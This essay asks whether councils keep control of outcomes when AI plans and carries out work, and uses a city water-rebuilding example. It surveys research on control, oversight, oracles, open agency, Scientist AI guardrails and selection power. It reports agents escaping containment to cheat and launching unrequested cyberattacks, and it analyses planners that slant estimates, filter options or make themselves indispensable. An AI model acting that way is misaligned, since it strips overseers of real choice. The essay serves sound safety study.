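# Smarter AI advisers and human control over outcomes: can a second, equally capable AI be the check?

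## What it means to control an outcome when AI plans and acts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly draw up plans and carry them out, and in some fields they do both better than people can. This raises the question of who determines what happens. One answer is that people do, because they choose among the plans. Another relies on a second AI system, about as capable as the first, to watch it and report what people would miss. To compare these answers, suppose a city has leaking water mains, a treatment works near the end of its life and lead pipes in the older districts. The council asks an AI system to plan the rebuilding and then carry it out by ordering materials, scheduling crews and adjusting the design when digging reveals something unexpected. The council votes on the plan. Some years later, the city has new pipes in some streets and old ones in others, a reservoir on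 one hill rather than another, and a water tariff to pay for the work. The question is who decided on these results.

In law, the council did, but whether it was in control is harder to say, partly because writers on AI use the word loosely. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, say that even long discussions of "loss of control" seldom establish what control is. They define being in control as being able to set goals that one can plausibly attain, and then attaining them reliably. They define a goal as a state of the world that somebody wants, or any of a set of such states. They exclude outcomes that would happen without anyone acting, such as the sunrise, and outcomes that come about by luck, such as a lottery win.

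"Safe water at every tap within ten years, at a price poor households can pay" is the right kind of goal because it is attainable but will not happen by itself. Control requires both halves of the definition, so a city lacks control if it has excellent water but cannot change its system's goal, or if its council can set any goal but gets a different outcome.

Chin and colleagues call anything that sets goals an *entity*, and whatever it uses to reach them a *system*. The council, the residents, the water department and each contractor are entities. The system includes pipes, crews, budgets and the AI. The two categories overlap. A contractor is part of the city's system but also has its own aims, and an AI that behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed way can count as an entity too, whether or not it is conscious.

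### Four conditions

On this account, an entity must meet four conditions to be in control. It must be able to set and reset goals. Its system must run a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. The system's responses must be varied enough to handle disturbances, and the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole.

Resetting goals matters because circumstances change. Goals range from the operational (this trench, this week) through the tactical and strategic to ideals such as public health, and people often save a higher goal by giving up a lower one. Suppose a drought in the fourth year shows that the chosen river cannot supply the city. The council can still pursue safe water if it can move money from the treatment works to leak repair. But it may be unable to do so if it has paid a great deal for an AI system that was built around the river scheme and that nobody on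 its staff could replace. Chin and colleagues describe this hardening of early goals as one way AI can take away the power to change course. The expense of replacing the system can be enough to cause this, even if the AI doesn't resist.

The loop starts with sensing, which includes measuring the effects of the last intervention. In the city, the system senses through pressure gauges, laboratory samples and residents' complaints, and intervenes through valves, crews and purchase orders. A fault anywhere in the loop can spoil the result. Chin and colleagues give the example of a bus company that cuts routes based on data from its timetable app, in which elderly passengers hardly appear. A water system that found leaks through smart meters would similarly overlook districts without them, and every later decision could be well reasoned but based on skewed data. Chin and colleagues also draw on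 a theorem, published by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, that a good regulator needs a good model of what it regulates. In the city, the AI system holds the detailed model of pipes, soil, demand and suppliers, while the council has a summary.

Variety of response comes from Ashby's earlier work, where it is called *requisite variety*. A heating system too weak for a blizzard lacks it, and so does a thermostat that reads the temperature once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do (intrinsic variety) from what it will do in practice (effective variety). Our council may have full legal power to stop any contract, but if no member can tell which contract to stop, the power goes unused and the council's effective variety is close to zero. Speed and volume also matter. A council that meets monthly cannot keep up with a system that reschedules work every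 hour. A thousand small design changes sent for approval in one week would also overwhelm it, even though the system would have consulted it on each one.

That leaves alignment between goals, which means that acting on one helps to bring about the other. In the paper's running example, a delivery company pays its drivers a bonus for parcels delivered, and counts a parcel as delivered when its barcode is scanned at the right address. A dishonest driver can therefore scan the code and keep the parcel. Similarly, an AI system that schedules crews to maximise metres of pipe laid would favour wide, empty roads over the cramped old streets where the lead pipes are. The goals of equals can also be misaligned, as when one manager dismisses staff to save money while another hires to raise output.

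Variety and alignment conflict, because every rule that ties the AI system more closely to the council's wishes also narrows what it can do when a main bursts at night. The council therefore cannot have complete control at every level, and Chin and colleagues do not ask for it. The council can control the outcome without directing every action, as a shepherd with a dog moves the flock without commanding each sheep.

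They define *f*(*g*, *s*) as "yes" when *g* is a plausible goal and the system *s* has a high chance of achieving it, and "no" otherwise. An entity controls a goal *g* if it has a system *s* available for which *f*(*g*, *s*) is "yes". An entity can control a goal without controlling its sub-goals, or the reverse. The city could control "safe water at every tap" without controlling the route of a single main. It could also approve every route and still end up with bad water. Any claim about control therefore needs to include who has it and at what level, since the mayor's office may be getting what it wants from the project while the eastern districts are not.

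Chin and colleagues argue that people control a social system, imperfectly but meaningfully, when they observe how it behaves and shape its conditions until it tends the right way. They are answering Watson and Brezovec (2025), who hold that nobody controls a system such as a city, because it runs on its own internal logic and outsiders can disturb it but never command it. Chin and colleagues seem right about a city's water supply. Nobody commands the rain or contractors' private motives, yet some cities reliably provide clean water and others do not, and a definition of control would be of little use if it covered both cases equally.

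### Controlling the AI and controlling the result

Chin and colleagues hold that people can lose control of a machine without losing control of what they care about, and the reverse. Most writing on loss of control treats it as a failure to constrain an AI system. But an AI working from bad sensor data could ruin the water supply while following every instruction. People can also lose control without any machine gaining it. The paper cites a December 2025 incident in which an AI agent inadvertently deleted and rewrote a software environment at Amazon's cloud service, leading to an outage of more than 13 hours. During the outage, customers could not do what they meant to do, and the agent was not in control either.

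The difference between the two kinds of control shrinks as the AI does more of the work. When one AI system both plans and runs the rebuilding, the city relies on that system for most of what it does about its water. If the system is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues goals its developers or users don't intend, the outcome is at risk no matter how clearly the council has stated its goals.

Oversight is something else again. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, point out that laws and standards use "oversight" and "control" as if they were the same. In their usage, control acts before or during operation, and its purpose is to prevent failures. A hard limit on pump pressure that no software can override is control. Oversight either works at the level of management and governance or comes after the event: it detects failures, repairs them, or gives somebody a reason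 to avoid the next one. An annual audit of the water project is oversight, and so is a citizen's right to appeal against a shut-off. (Their "control" refers to measures placed on a particular system, which is narrower than control over outcomes.)

Oversight that aims to prevent harm depends on control. A chlorine alarm, for example, protects nobody unless someone can close a valve in time. Oversight after the event depends on being able to reverse or repair the damage, as a bank often can by cancelling a fraudulent payment. Some decisions, such as where to build a reservoir, are hard to reverse.

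Manheim and Homewood also require the overseer to understand the system well enough and to be able to detect its failures. Another round of review helps when human reviewers miss something because they are tired or careless, but not when they lack the understanding needed to recognise that type of failure. For example, a council gains little from having its engineers read the plan again if they cannot follow the hydraulic model.

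A human signature proves little for the same reason. Manheim and Homewood describe automated processes in which a person's job is to approve a decision the computer has already made, which gives the appearance of oversight. Chin and colleagues describe a promotion that Starbucks ran in South Korea in May 2026. Many people took its slogan, reportedly written by a generative AI tool, as mockery of the country's democracy movement. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval, but some signed without opening the attachments, and the slogan itself was reportedly added later and never submitted for approval.

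### Who does what

The phrase "the AI runs the project" can cover several jobs. An *adviser* proposes or assesses plans but does not carry them out. A *planner* searches through possible courses of action and decides which ones people see. For example, it might compare ten thousand layouts for the water network and show the council three. An *executor* carries out the chosen plan and decides the details the plan leaves open. If the plan calls for new mains in the eastern district, the executor chooses the supplier and the order of the streets, and decides what to do when a crew hits an unmapped gas line. A *checker* is an AI system that examines, criticises or watches another AI system. The human decision-maker, here the council, sets the goals and accepts or rejects the plans.

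One piece of software can fill several of these roles, and in the city's case the planner is also the executor. The researcher Eric Drexler's case for lasting human choice depends on keeping such roles separate. Chin and colleagues give governments and companies related advice, which is to let AI set lower-level goals, subject to checks, but have it only supply analysis for higher-level ones, without suggesting what those goals should be. They reason that a mistaken operational goal shows up quickly, while a mistaken strategy is hard to recognise even some time after people have acted on it, and that AI has fewer past examples of strategy to learn from. But an adviser that chooses which three plans reach the council has become a planner, even if it is still called an adviser.

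The boundary between a checker and the system it checks isn't fixed either. Manheim and Homewood point out that a factory line with quality control at the end can be described as two systems, one overseeing the other, or as a single system with a built-in control. They regard the choice as a management decision with practical effects. A planner with an AI checker can also be described either way. If we treat the two as one system, we can't judge how well it behaves just from the fact that it includes a checker.

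### Two capability gaps

How well anyone can judge a plan depends on the *capability gap*, which is the difference in ability at the task between the judge and whoever's work is being judged. By late 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI, gives no reliable measurements beyond 16 hours. AI also writes most of the code at leading laboratories. It writes 90 percent at the AI company Anthropic, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and in April it wrote 75 percent of new code at Google, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

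Such figures are an imprecise guide to the size of the gap. METR times human experts on a set of mostly software tasks, then fits a curve to an AI agent's successes and failures to estimate the task length at which the agent would succeed half the time. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had too few very long tasks to tell strong models apart.

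The gap also depends on the kind of work, and people are still better at some of it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extended METR's measurements in November with longer and more open-ended tasks. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026), and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on the ordinary work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for employees. In the city, then, the AI system may be far better than the council's engineers at working out pipe flows but worse at judging which district will tolerate a dry summer.

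For any one task, *h* is the ability of the city council and its engineers, *a* is the AI planner's and *b* is the AI checker's. A checker as good as the planner closes the gap between the two AI systems, *a* − *b*, but leaves the gap between the planner and the people, *a* − *h*, unchanged. The council also has to judge the checker's reports, across a gap, *b* − *h*, that is just as wide. Scalable oversight is the collective name for methods that try to let a weaker party supervise a stronger AI system, often with AI help.

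Does the council still control what happens to the city's water if it only chooses among plans that an AI system has drawn up and will carry out? If not, would a second, equally capable system help?

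## The view that people stay in control by choosing among AI-made plans

On one view, the council controls what happens to the city's water and can keep doing so however capable AI becomes. Few councillors could ever size a pump or design a filter bed. They have always chosen among engineers' plans and paid contractors to carry them out, and nobody concludes that the engineers govern the city. If AI systems take over the engineers' work, the plans get better and the same people choose among them. Those who hold this view rely on dividing the work so that the systems with the best answers never have the power to act on them unasked. They don't usually assume that the systems will be loyal.

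### Oracles and tools

The oldest version of the idea is the *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. A council that asks an oracle where to put a reservoir can ignore the answer, and still has to build the reservoir itself. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on LessWrong, an online forum that has long discussed AI risk, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a 2012 paper, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom examined how people might confine an oracle and measure its accuracy, and how it might manipulate the people who question it. According to LessWrong's summary, they cautiously concluded that an oracle is probably safer than an equally general AI that is free to act.

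Also in 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a more modest model, in which AI is a "tool" rather than an "agent". He was criticising the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, for neglecting this distinction. His example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could but has no goal that it tries to maximise. It scores the possible routes and displays the results, and the driver decides where to go. On this account, nobody has to confine a powerful tool, because it has no aims of its own to pursue.

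The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this was too easy. To give a true answer, a system has to pick it out from many false ones, which he regarded as a search with a goal. More computing power would help the search, so a capable enough oracle might have a reason to acquire it at people's expense. Later proposals had to deal with the question of whether a system can be very good at finding the truth without having such a reason.

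Steven Byrnes argued in *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* that an outside auditor has some chance of checking that a system only puts text on a screen, whereas "this agent's impact is low enough" has no clear threshold, so people would argue over it case by case. He also argued that turning an oracle into a free agent should take more technical work than removing the restraints from an agent. Byrnes was assuming that an honest oracle already existed, and in 2022 he added a note that the post contains errors and no longer reflects his thinking. Even so, a rule about what a system may do still seems easier to audit than a rule about its goals.

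### Drexler's agency architecture

An oracle AI only answers questions, so it can't lay a city's pipes. Eric Drexler's proposal is meant for work of this kind, in which AI both plans and acts. In *The Open Agency Model*, he argues for replacing the single opaque agent with an "open agency", in which people guide the work and many AI systems do different parts of it. He thinks the model fits best where a human project would need several skills coordinated over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. He explains the division of labour most plainly in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

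First, generative models compete to write plans and to criticise them. For the city, one model might propose a new treatment works on the river. Another might propose repairing leaks first and building a smaller works later, and point out that the river plan's flow figures leave out the dry years. Each plan must be written in a form that other systems can carry out, so people can often read it too. A single agent's plan, by contrast, may exist only as internal activity that nobody can inspect. *The Open Agency Model* treats a badly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection. One reader replied that people should examine the internal workings of the models that produce a plan, as well as the written plan itself.

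People then choose with the help of other AI systems, which compete to find problems in the plans and to discuss the options. The council might learn from one adviser that the river plan leaves lead pipes in the eastern districts for eight years, and from another that the leak-repair plan depends on a supplier with a poor record. The council can reject every plan and ask for more.

Once the council has voted, specialised agents carry out the plan in limited steps, competing to deliver reliable work on time and within budget. One orders pipe for a single district, and another schedules the crews there. Neither is assigned the whole rebuilding, and the city can give the next district to a different system if the first does poorly.

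Meanwhile, another set of systems monitors budgets, milestones and compliance with regulations, and reports to people. If drought comes in the fourth year, the monitors report it, the council asks for revised plans, and the cycle begins again. Researchers often treat *corrigibility*, an AI system's readiness to accept correction, as a hard problem. Drexler thinks this structure provides it, because any sensible plan includes ways to revise it. If he is right, the council can still change its goals.

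Drexler claims that even at superintelligent levels of ability, neither the parts of this arrangement nor the whole would amount to "a superintelligent AI". He says that dividing the labour does not imply dividing the competence, so each part could still be highly capable. His architecture describes roles, and the same broadly capable model could fill several of them. A planning model might have more expertise in hydraulics than any living engineer, but it has no standing goal for the city's water and no means to pursue one, because its task ends when it submits a plan. The whole system has ample means, but its goals come from the council, and it contains no single mind that could set different ones.

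Drexler compares his architecture to large organisations, which he calls superhuman already. A water company builds and runs things that no employee could build or run alone, but its owners deal with departments, budgets, auditors and competing bidders, and don't have to treat the company as a rival intelligence. He expects organisations to move towards his architecture as they add AI to one job after another, without anyone having to impose it.

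He concludes from this that guaranteeing a superintelligent entity will behave well is unnecessary, because nobody needs to package intelligence as an entity. It would also be insufficient, since careless or malicious people could still build something dangerous. He still considers progress in alignment extremely important, in part because it makes AI more useful.

The argument depends on the planning models, advisers and monitors staying within their roles. If they worked together against the council, their roles would be separate in name only, and Drexler separately sets out conditions that he thinks would make such collusion fail. The comparison with organisations is also weaker in one respect, because the council has to rely on AI advisers, with which people have little experience compared with human engineers. A company's directors may know less than its engineers, but they can hire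 other engineers of roughly equal ability, and they have decades of experience of how engineers go wrong.

### Advisers people could trust

In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Ben Goldhaber argues that AI advisers could greatly improve human decisions. He wants humanity to be able to recognise and avoid an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems design ever more capable AI systems, if it really is dangerous. He thinks AI advisers could make this possible if they met three conditions. People would have to trust them, the advisers would have to deserve that trust by using reliable methods for finding out what is true, and their reasoning would need enough common ground for people and other advisers to rely on one another's conclusions.

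The last condition is unusual because Goldhaber wants people to know that others are getting equally good advice, not just to get good advice themselves. In one of his scenarios, everyone in the world has a truthful adviser. Most people learn that they stand to lose from an uncontrolled explosion, and each realises that the others have learned this too. That shared knowledge shifts public opinion enough to halt the race. In the other scenario, advisers explain the strategic situation to all governments, so that none blunders into a conflict by misreading the others.

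The same mechanism could work on a smaller scale. Residents of the eastern and western districts may never agree on who should pay for new pipes. But if each side's adviser can check the other's reasoning, the two sides might agree on how much lead is in the water. The council would then be choosing between interests that really do conflict.

Goldhaber argues that nobody should build advisers to promote a particular policy, including his own, because an answer fixed in advance would destroy the trust the scheme needs. He also lists many ways the scheme could fail. Advisers might flatter their users and reinforce their existing beliefs. Their makers' interests might influence the advice, and he notes that AI companies have a strong incentive to play down catastrophic risk. Many groups will call their systems truthful, and people may be unable to tell which ones are. Good advisers might take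 longer to build than merely clever ones. Relying on advisers could also gradually lead people to stop deciding anything.

The remaining danger on his list, and the most troublesome for the council, is that it may be too hard to check that the advice is accurate and wise. If recognising a good adviser takes as much expertise as recognising a good plan, hiring advisers doesn't solve the problem. Goldhaber thinks people have a good chance of overcoming all these dangers through evaluations, audits and shared institutions, but he says it isn't clear that they will.

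### Scientist AI

Another approach is to build an adviser that has no interests of its own that could influence its advice. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, is trying to do this. He is concerned partly about how AI agents already behave. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) describes agents that escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and launched cyberattacks that nobody had asked for.

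Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability for each answer. They intended it to help scientists, help design more capable AI safely, and act as a *guardrail* that checks what an AI agent is about to do and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

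*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the central component, the Predictor, which takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, the Predictor takes the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 and returns 0.05. The council could enter "lead at the tap in the eastern districts will exceed the legal limit in 2031".

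Two features of the training are supposed to keep goals out of the Predictor. Ordinary language models learn by imitating human writing, which is full of people flattering, scheming and protecting themselves. The Predictor's training data would instead separate "this is true" from "somebody said this". If a supplier's brochure called a pipe lining safe for fifty years, the data would record only that the supplier made the claim. The Predictor would have to weigh that claim against the other evidence to judge whether the lining is safe.

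The other feature is *consequence-invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers fit it to a fixed body of data. They are not allowed to choose between two versions based on which led to better results in use, though they may add those results to the data for a later version. This partly answers Yudkowsky's worry. More computers might well help the Predictor to be right, but acquiring them would not have improved any version's score in training.

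#### The guardrail and the safety theorem

The guardrail compares two estimates, the probability of a specified harm if the system goes ahead and the probability if it holds back. Bengio and colleagues state the rule for releasing the Predictor's own answers, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the plan to use it on other systems' actions as well. If *p* is the first probability and *p*₀ the second, the guardrail blocks the step when

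log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) − log(*p*₀ / (1 − *p*₀)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that people set. Suppose the city's executor wants to reopen a repaired main before the laboratory results arrive. The Predictor puts the chance of contaminated water at 3 percent if the main reopens and 1 percent if it stays shut. Reopening would roughly triple the odds, so a guardrail with a threshold set at a doubling would stop it.

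People would still decide what counts as harm and how much risk to accept, so the proposal fits the view that people remain in control. But the rule assumes that holding back is the cautious choice, which may not be true if the shut main supplies a hospital. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis. Many steps that each fall below the threshold could also add up to a serious harm, as when a thousand small design changes together ruin the network. The designers would therefore need a limit on the total as well.

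Training might still produce a Predictor with hidden goals, which would rate dangerous steps as safe. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability of this. They sort all possible Predictors into bands by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

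The proof takes a few lines, and the hard part is showing that *C* and *R* are small. The argument for a small *R* is that serious harm would take many wrong answers that all fit the same plan. Bengio and colleagues imagine a chatbot that could do severe damage only if the guardrail misjudged 100 conversational turns with each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They offer this only as an illustration, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption of independence, which would fail if a single hidden goal produced all the mistakes. They reply that Predictors with such a goal would still be rare and that training would not favour them. That is plausible, but nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly. Experiments could show that a proposed value is too low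 but could not by themselves certify that it is right.

The theorem also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or larger agents that developers build around the Predictor, all of which a city would worry about. If the data contain no sign that a pipe lining is toxic, even an honest Predictor will rate it as safe.

#### What LawZero has built so far

Scientist AI is still mostly a design. The 2026 paper gives requirements for the step that separates facts from claims, but no finished algorithm, and it leaves experimental tests of its main assumptions to future work. LawZero also lists an experimental paper among its research, but the experiments used ordinary language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, not a Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the models' internal activity and found that the models could often identify which sentence had been affected. This may matter for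 whether a model can detect that it is in training.

LawZero now has funding for such a test. In July 2026 it announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the core components at scale. In September Canada and Germany provided C$300 million (Riehl, 2026, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for systems such as Claude and Gemini (Be Giant, 2026, *How to keep AI in check?*).

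### Facts and plans

All these proposals rest on the idea that a system which only tells the truth doesn't steer events, even when people act on what it tells them. A commenter on the forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argued for this by contrasting an oracle with an agent, which chooses its outputs for their effects and so will change them if it expects people to respond differently. Suppose an agent wants a reservoir built on the north hill. If the council trusts cost estimates, the agent will slant its cost estimates, and if the council cares more about earthquakes, it will emphasize a fault line under the south hill. An oracle reports the same costs and the same fault line whatever the council means to do with them. Its answers affect where the reservoir goes, but they don't favor the north hill under every set of priorities the council might have.

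The same commenter put training methods on a spectrum. At one end, developers train a system for years on a company's share price, with constant feedback from the world, and the system would almost certainly become a powerful agent. At the other end, they train a system only on whether its answers are correct. That system could still become an agent by accident, but this seems much less likely. This is a reasonable argument about probabilities, and it doesn't need a sharp line between agents and other systems.

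Another commenter thought the paper made that distinction too sharp. A program that grades chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player once someone plays the move it grades highest. Similarly, people could ask an oracle what code to put in a robot and then install whatever it wrote.

Accuracy also doesn't always determine which answer the Predictor should give. Suppose lenders will buy the city's water bonds if the Predictor forecasts that the sale will succeed, and stay away if it forecasts failure. Either forecast would come true, so there is still a choice to make. The 2025 and 2026 papers both try to keep that choice out of the Predictor. The 2025 paper suggests asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the system's answer has no influence. The 2026 paper has separate software choose between forecasts that would each come true, using criteria that people can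 audit.

A request for a plan usually has many acceptable answers, so the choice among them has to rest on something other than truth. "How thick is the pipe wall under Mill Street?" has one right answer, but "How should we rebuild the water supply?" has thousands of acceptable ones, which differ in who gets clean water first and who pays. LessWrong's entry on oracles similarly distinguishes a system that answers questions from an "advisor" that says what people ought to do, and holds that the advisor would need a full grasp of human values. The commenter who defended oracles granted that people could draw more agency out of one by asking it for plans, but found this much less worrying than connecting it to the world in a feedback loop. Bengio and colleagues warn that anyone could use such a loop to turn a Scientist AI into an agent, by asking it what to do next to reach a goal and feeding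 back the results of each step.

The council can avoid some of this by asking factual questions about plans it already has. For each plan, it could ask how likely it is that every tap will be safe within ten years, that the tariff will stay below a given level, or that the eastern districts will still have lead pipes in year five. The answers would let the council compare plans by its own priorities. But in Drexler's architecture, other AI systems still write the plans.

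## The argument that whoever plans and carries out the work decides the outcome

The council in Drexler's architecture can reject any plan and ask for another, so its vote is real. A sceptic can grant this and still reply that the vote settles very little, because whoever draws up the plans and carries them out settles most of the rest. The argument has four premises:

1. The planner chooses which options people see.
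2. The planner also describes what each option would do, and people choose on the strength of those descriptions.
3. The planner knows of consequences that people have no way to check.
4. The executor settles whatever the chosen plan leaves open.

If all four hold, people can keep a formal right to choose but have little influence on what happens. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on how people work with language models, argues more cautiously that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action it carries out.

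None of the premises requires the AI to be hostile, or even to have goals of its own. The argument is therefore narrower than the one in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, by the research group AI Impacts (2024). In that version, AI systems become much better than people at making decisions, so people hand most decisions to them. The systems also manipulate situations and so end up making decisions that nobody gave them. People lose control of the future, which then turns out badly by human standards. The sceptic about the city doesn't have to assume the manipulation or the bad outcome. The AI may not have to think better than people do, since AI Impacts suggests that cheaper or faster decisions could be enough.

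In *Towards Selection as Power*, de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), two researchers at the bank Santander, call the planner's influence *selection power*. This is the capacity to affect outcomes by shaping the set of candidate options, deciding which of them people see, and framing those that remain. They treat it as separate from the power to act, and think it is often the larger risk where decisions are regulated and hard to reverse. A system can pass every audit and still exercise it. For example, all three plans before the council might meet the water-quality law and the budget, with full explanations attached, and still leave the eastern districts until last.

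### Cutting a thousand plans to three

Suppose the planner drafts 1,000 plans for the water supply and discards 997, and the council picks one of the three that remain. Information theory measures this narrowing in *bits*, where each halving of a set of equally likely options counts as one bit. The planner's cut from 1,000 plans to three is log₂(1,000 / 3), or about 8.4 bits, and the council's choice among three is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so by this measure the planner did 84 percent of the selecting.

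The council may still be in control. It might have told the planner to drop any plan that leaves lead pipes in the ground after year five or pushes the tariff above a set level, and to rank the rest by how soon the poorest districts get safe water. If the planner did exactly that, it removed the 997 plans because of the council's goals, and different goals would have produced a different shortlist. The council would be setting goals and reliably achieving them, which is what control over an outcome means. The 8.4 bits measure how much the council depends on the planner. A planner that picked three plans at random would also account for 8.4 bits, without directing the outcome toward any goal.

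An unfaithful planner, by contrast, can decide a lot with far fewer bits. If 100 of the 1,000 plans put the reservoir on the north hill and the planner shows only plans from that group, it has settled the site with log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. It can still leave the council a real choice between three tariffs. The executor's share can be larger than the planner's or the council's. Twenty yes-or-no decisions left open in the plan come to 20 bits, though most of them may concern which street to dig first, because bits measure how many possibilities someone ruled out, not how much anyone cared about them.

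So the outcome depends heavily on whether the planner filters faithfully, which the council could try to check by reading a random sample of the rejected plans. If one in ten of them would suit the council better than anything on the shortlist, a sample of 20 has an 88 percent chance of containing at least one. If only one in a hundred would, the chance falls to 18 percent. The test also depends on councillors recognising a better plan when they read it, and it can't uncover plans that the planner never drafted.

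De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz would take the filtering away from the AI instead. In their design, the agent may reason as it likes, but an outside process generates the candidates, fixed rules narrow them down using randomness that the agent can't predict, and the system stops visibly when something goes wrong. They tested the design on financial scenarios, attacking it by manipulating scores and the order and framing of options. The agent could no longer dictate the result, although the selections still clustered on some options. They did not test manipulation of the human decision-maker or collusion between agents. A city could use this design, but someone would have to write rules good enough to pick out three worthwhile water plans, which is much of the work the city wanted the planner to do.

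Faithful filtering also needs goals to be faithful to. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that most accounts of AI assistance assume a person or group already knows what it wants, whereas in large, irreversible decisions people often work this out while looking at the options. A council may not know whether it would flood a popular valley for a lower tariff until it sees a plan that does so. AI systems also turn loose ideas into measurable ones, such as need into predicted cost. If the planner measures a district's need by the cost of its leaks, a district with lead pipes that poison the water but don't leak will seem to have little need. Ji calls the result an "illusion of opting", in which people seem to make a meaningful choice while becoming less able to form and revise their aims, and holds that it can arise even when there are plenty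 of options. Human consultants shape their clients' aims too, and Ji's argument is philosophical, with no estimate of how often the harm occurs. But it does show that even when a council gets what it asked for, the planner may have influenced the request.

### Plans that people know only by their summaries

Karnofsky's tool AI would summarise its best plan in a form the user could understand, much as Google Maps draws a route. This works well for a car journey because a line on a map leaves out little that a driver cares about. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) asked what happens when the plan is much more complicated.

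His example is a superintelligent tool that people ask to prevent human suffering. An effective plan would be a long series of steps, such as running a certain algorithm, funding a certain laboratory and emailing a certain politician, and nobody could tell from the steps what the outcome would be. The plans would not be labelled "kill everyone" or "cure all diseases", so people could not simply pick the second. They would have to rely on the tool's summary, so somebody has to define a good summary. If a good summary is one that people will later agree was accurate, a plan can score well by changing people's minds. If the definition lists objective criteria, anything missing from the list, such as human autonomy, is ignored.

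Armstrong pointed out that people can't compare several summaries and choose the best, because they don't know what is being summarized. Practice on simple problems, where people can check the answer, would not guarantee accuracy on plans too large to check. He thought spot checks were better than nothing but not much of a safeguard. The council's sample of 20 rejected plans has the same problem if the planner also wrote their descriptions.

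The city's river plan might consist of 40,000 work orders, of which the council sees a two-page summary. The sentence "Disruption in the eastern districts will be moderate" could be a fair description of traffic but leave out two summers of low water pressure. This can happen even if the planner hides nothing. Any summary that short will leave out nearly everything, so whoever writes it decides what the council will be able to object to.

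Armstrong also worried about which plans would rank highest. A plan that people abandon halfway fails, so a tool that scores plans by their chance of success would favour ones that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. It would also favour plans that keep people returning to the tool, since a capable AI's continued help makes success more likely. A rebuilding scheme that only the planner can manage might outrank a simpler one that the city's own staff could take over, even though no one had told the planner to make itself indispensable.

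Readers of the post objected that Armstrong had assumed a far more powerful and more opaque system than Karnofsky had in mind. One argued that a tool doesn't try to bring about a high score and only reports which plans have one. This is a fair answer to part of the case. The tool has a reason to make its list seductive only if the score includes people's reactions to the list, and the training rules for Scientist AI are meant to exclude those reactions. But the tool would still favour plans that nobody can stop, because they are more likely to succeed, and even an honest tool would have to compress 40,000 work orders into two pages.

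### Advice taken on faith

Yudkowsky answered Karnofsky at more length in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). Karnofsky had sketched his tool as a short program that goes through all possible actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores it by what the user wants and reports the highest-scoring action. Yudkowsky objected that nobody had explained how the program determines what the user wants, how it predicts consequences, how it finds a good plan without examining every possible one, or how it explains the plan to the user.

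How a planner searches matters because it can't examine every option. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Such programs use fast methods that find a path close to the best, so the exact route depends on the algorithm. Two planners that both understood the council's goals perfectly could therefore produce different shortlists. The council wouldn't care about some of the differences, but others might decide which side of the river gets clean water first.

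Yudkowsky used the chess computer Deep Blue to show how hard an AI's advice can be to explain. When it recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of possible continuations, each ending in a position that the program has rated by a formula. In his other example, an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, and people can't verify that the protein will fold as promised. Unlike the pawn move, the protein can be made and tested in a laboratory, so people there can judge the advice without following the reasoning. The city can test a pipe lining in one street before it buys the rest, but it can't test a reservoir before building it.

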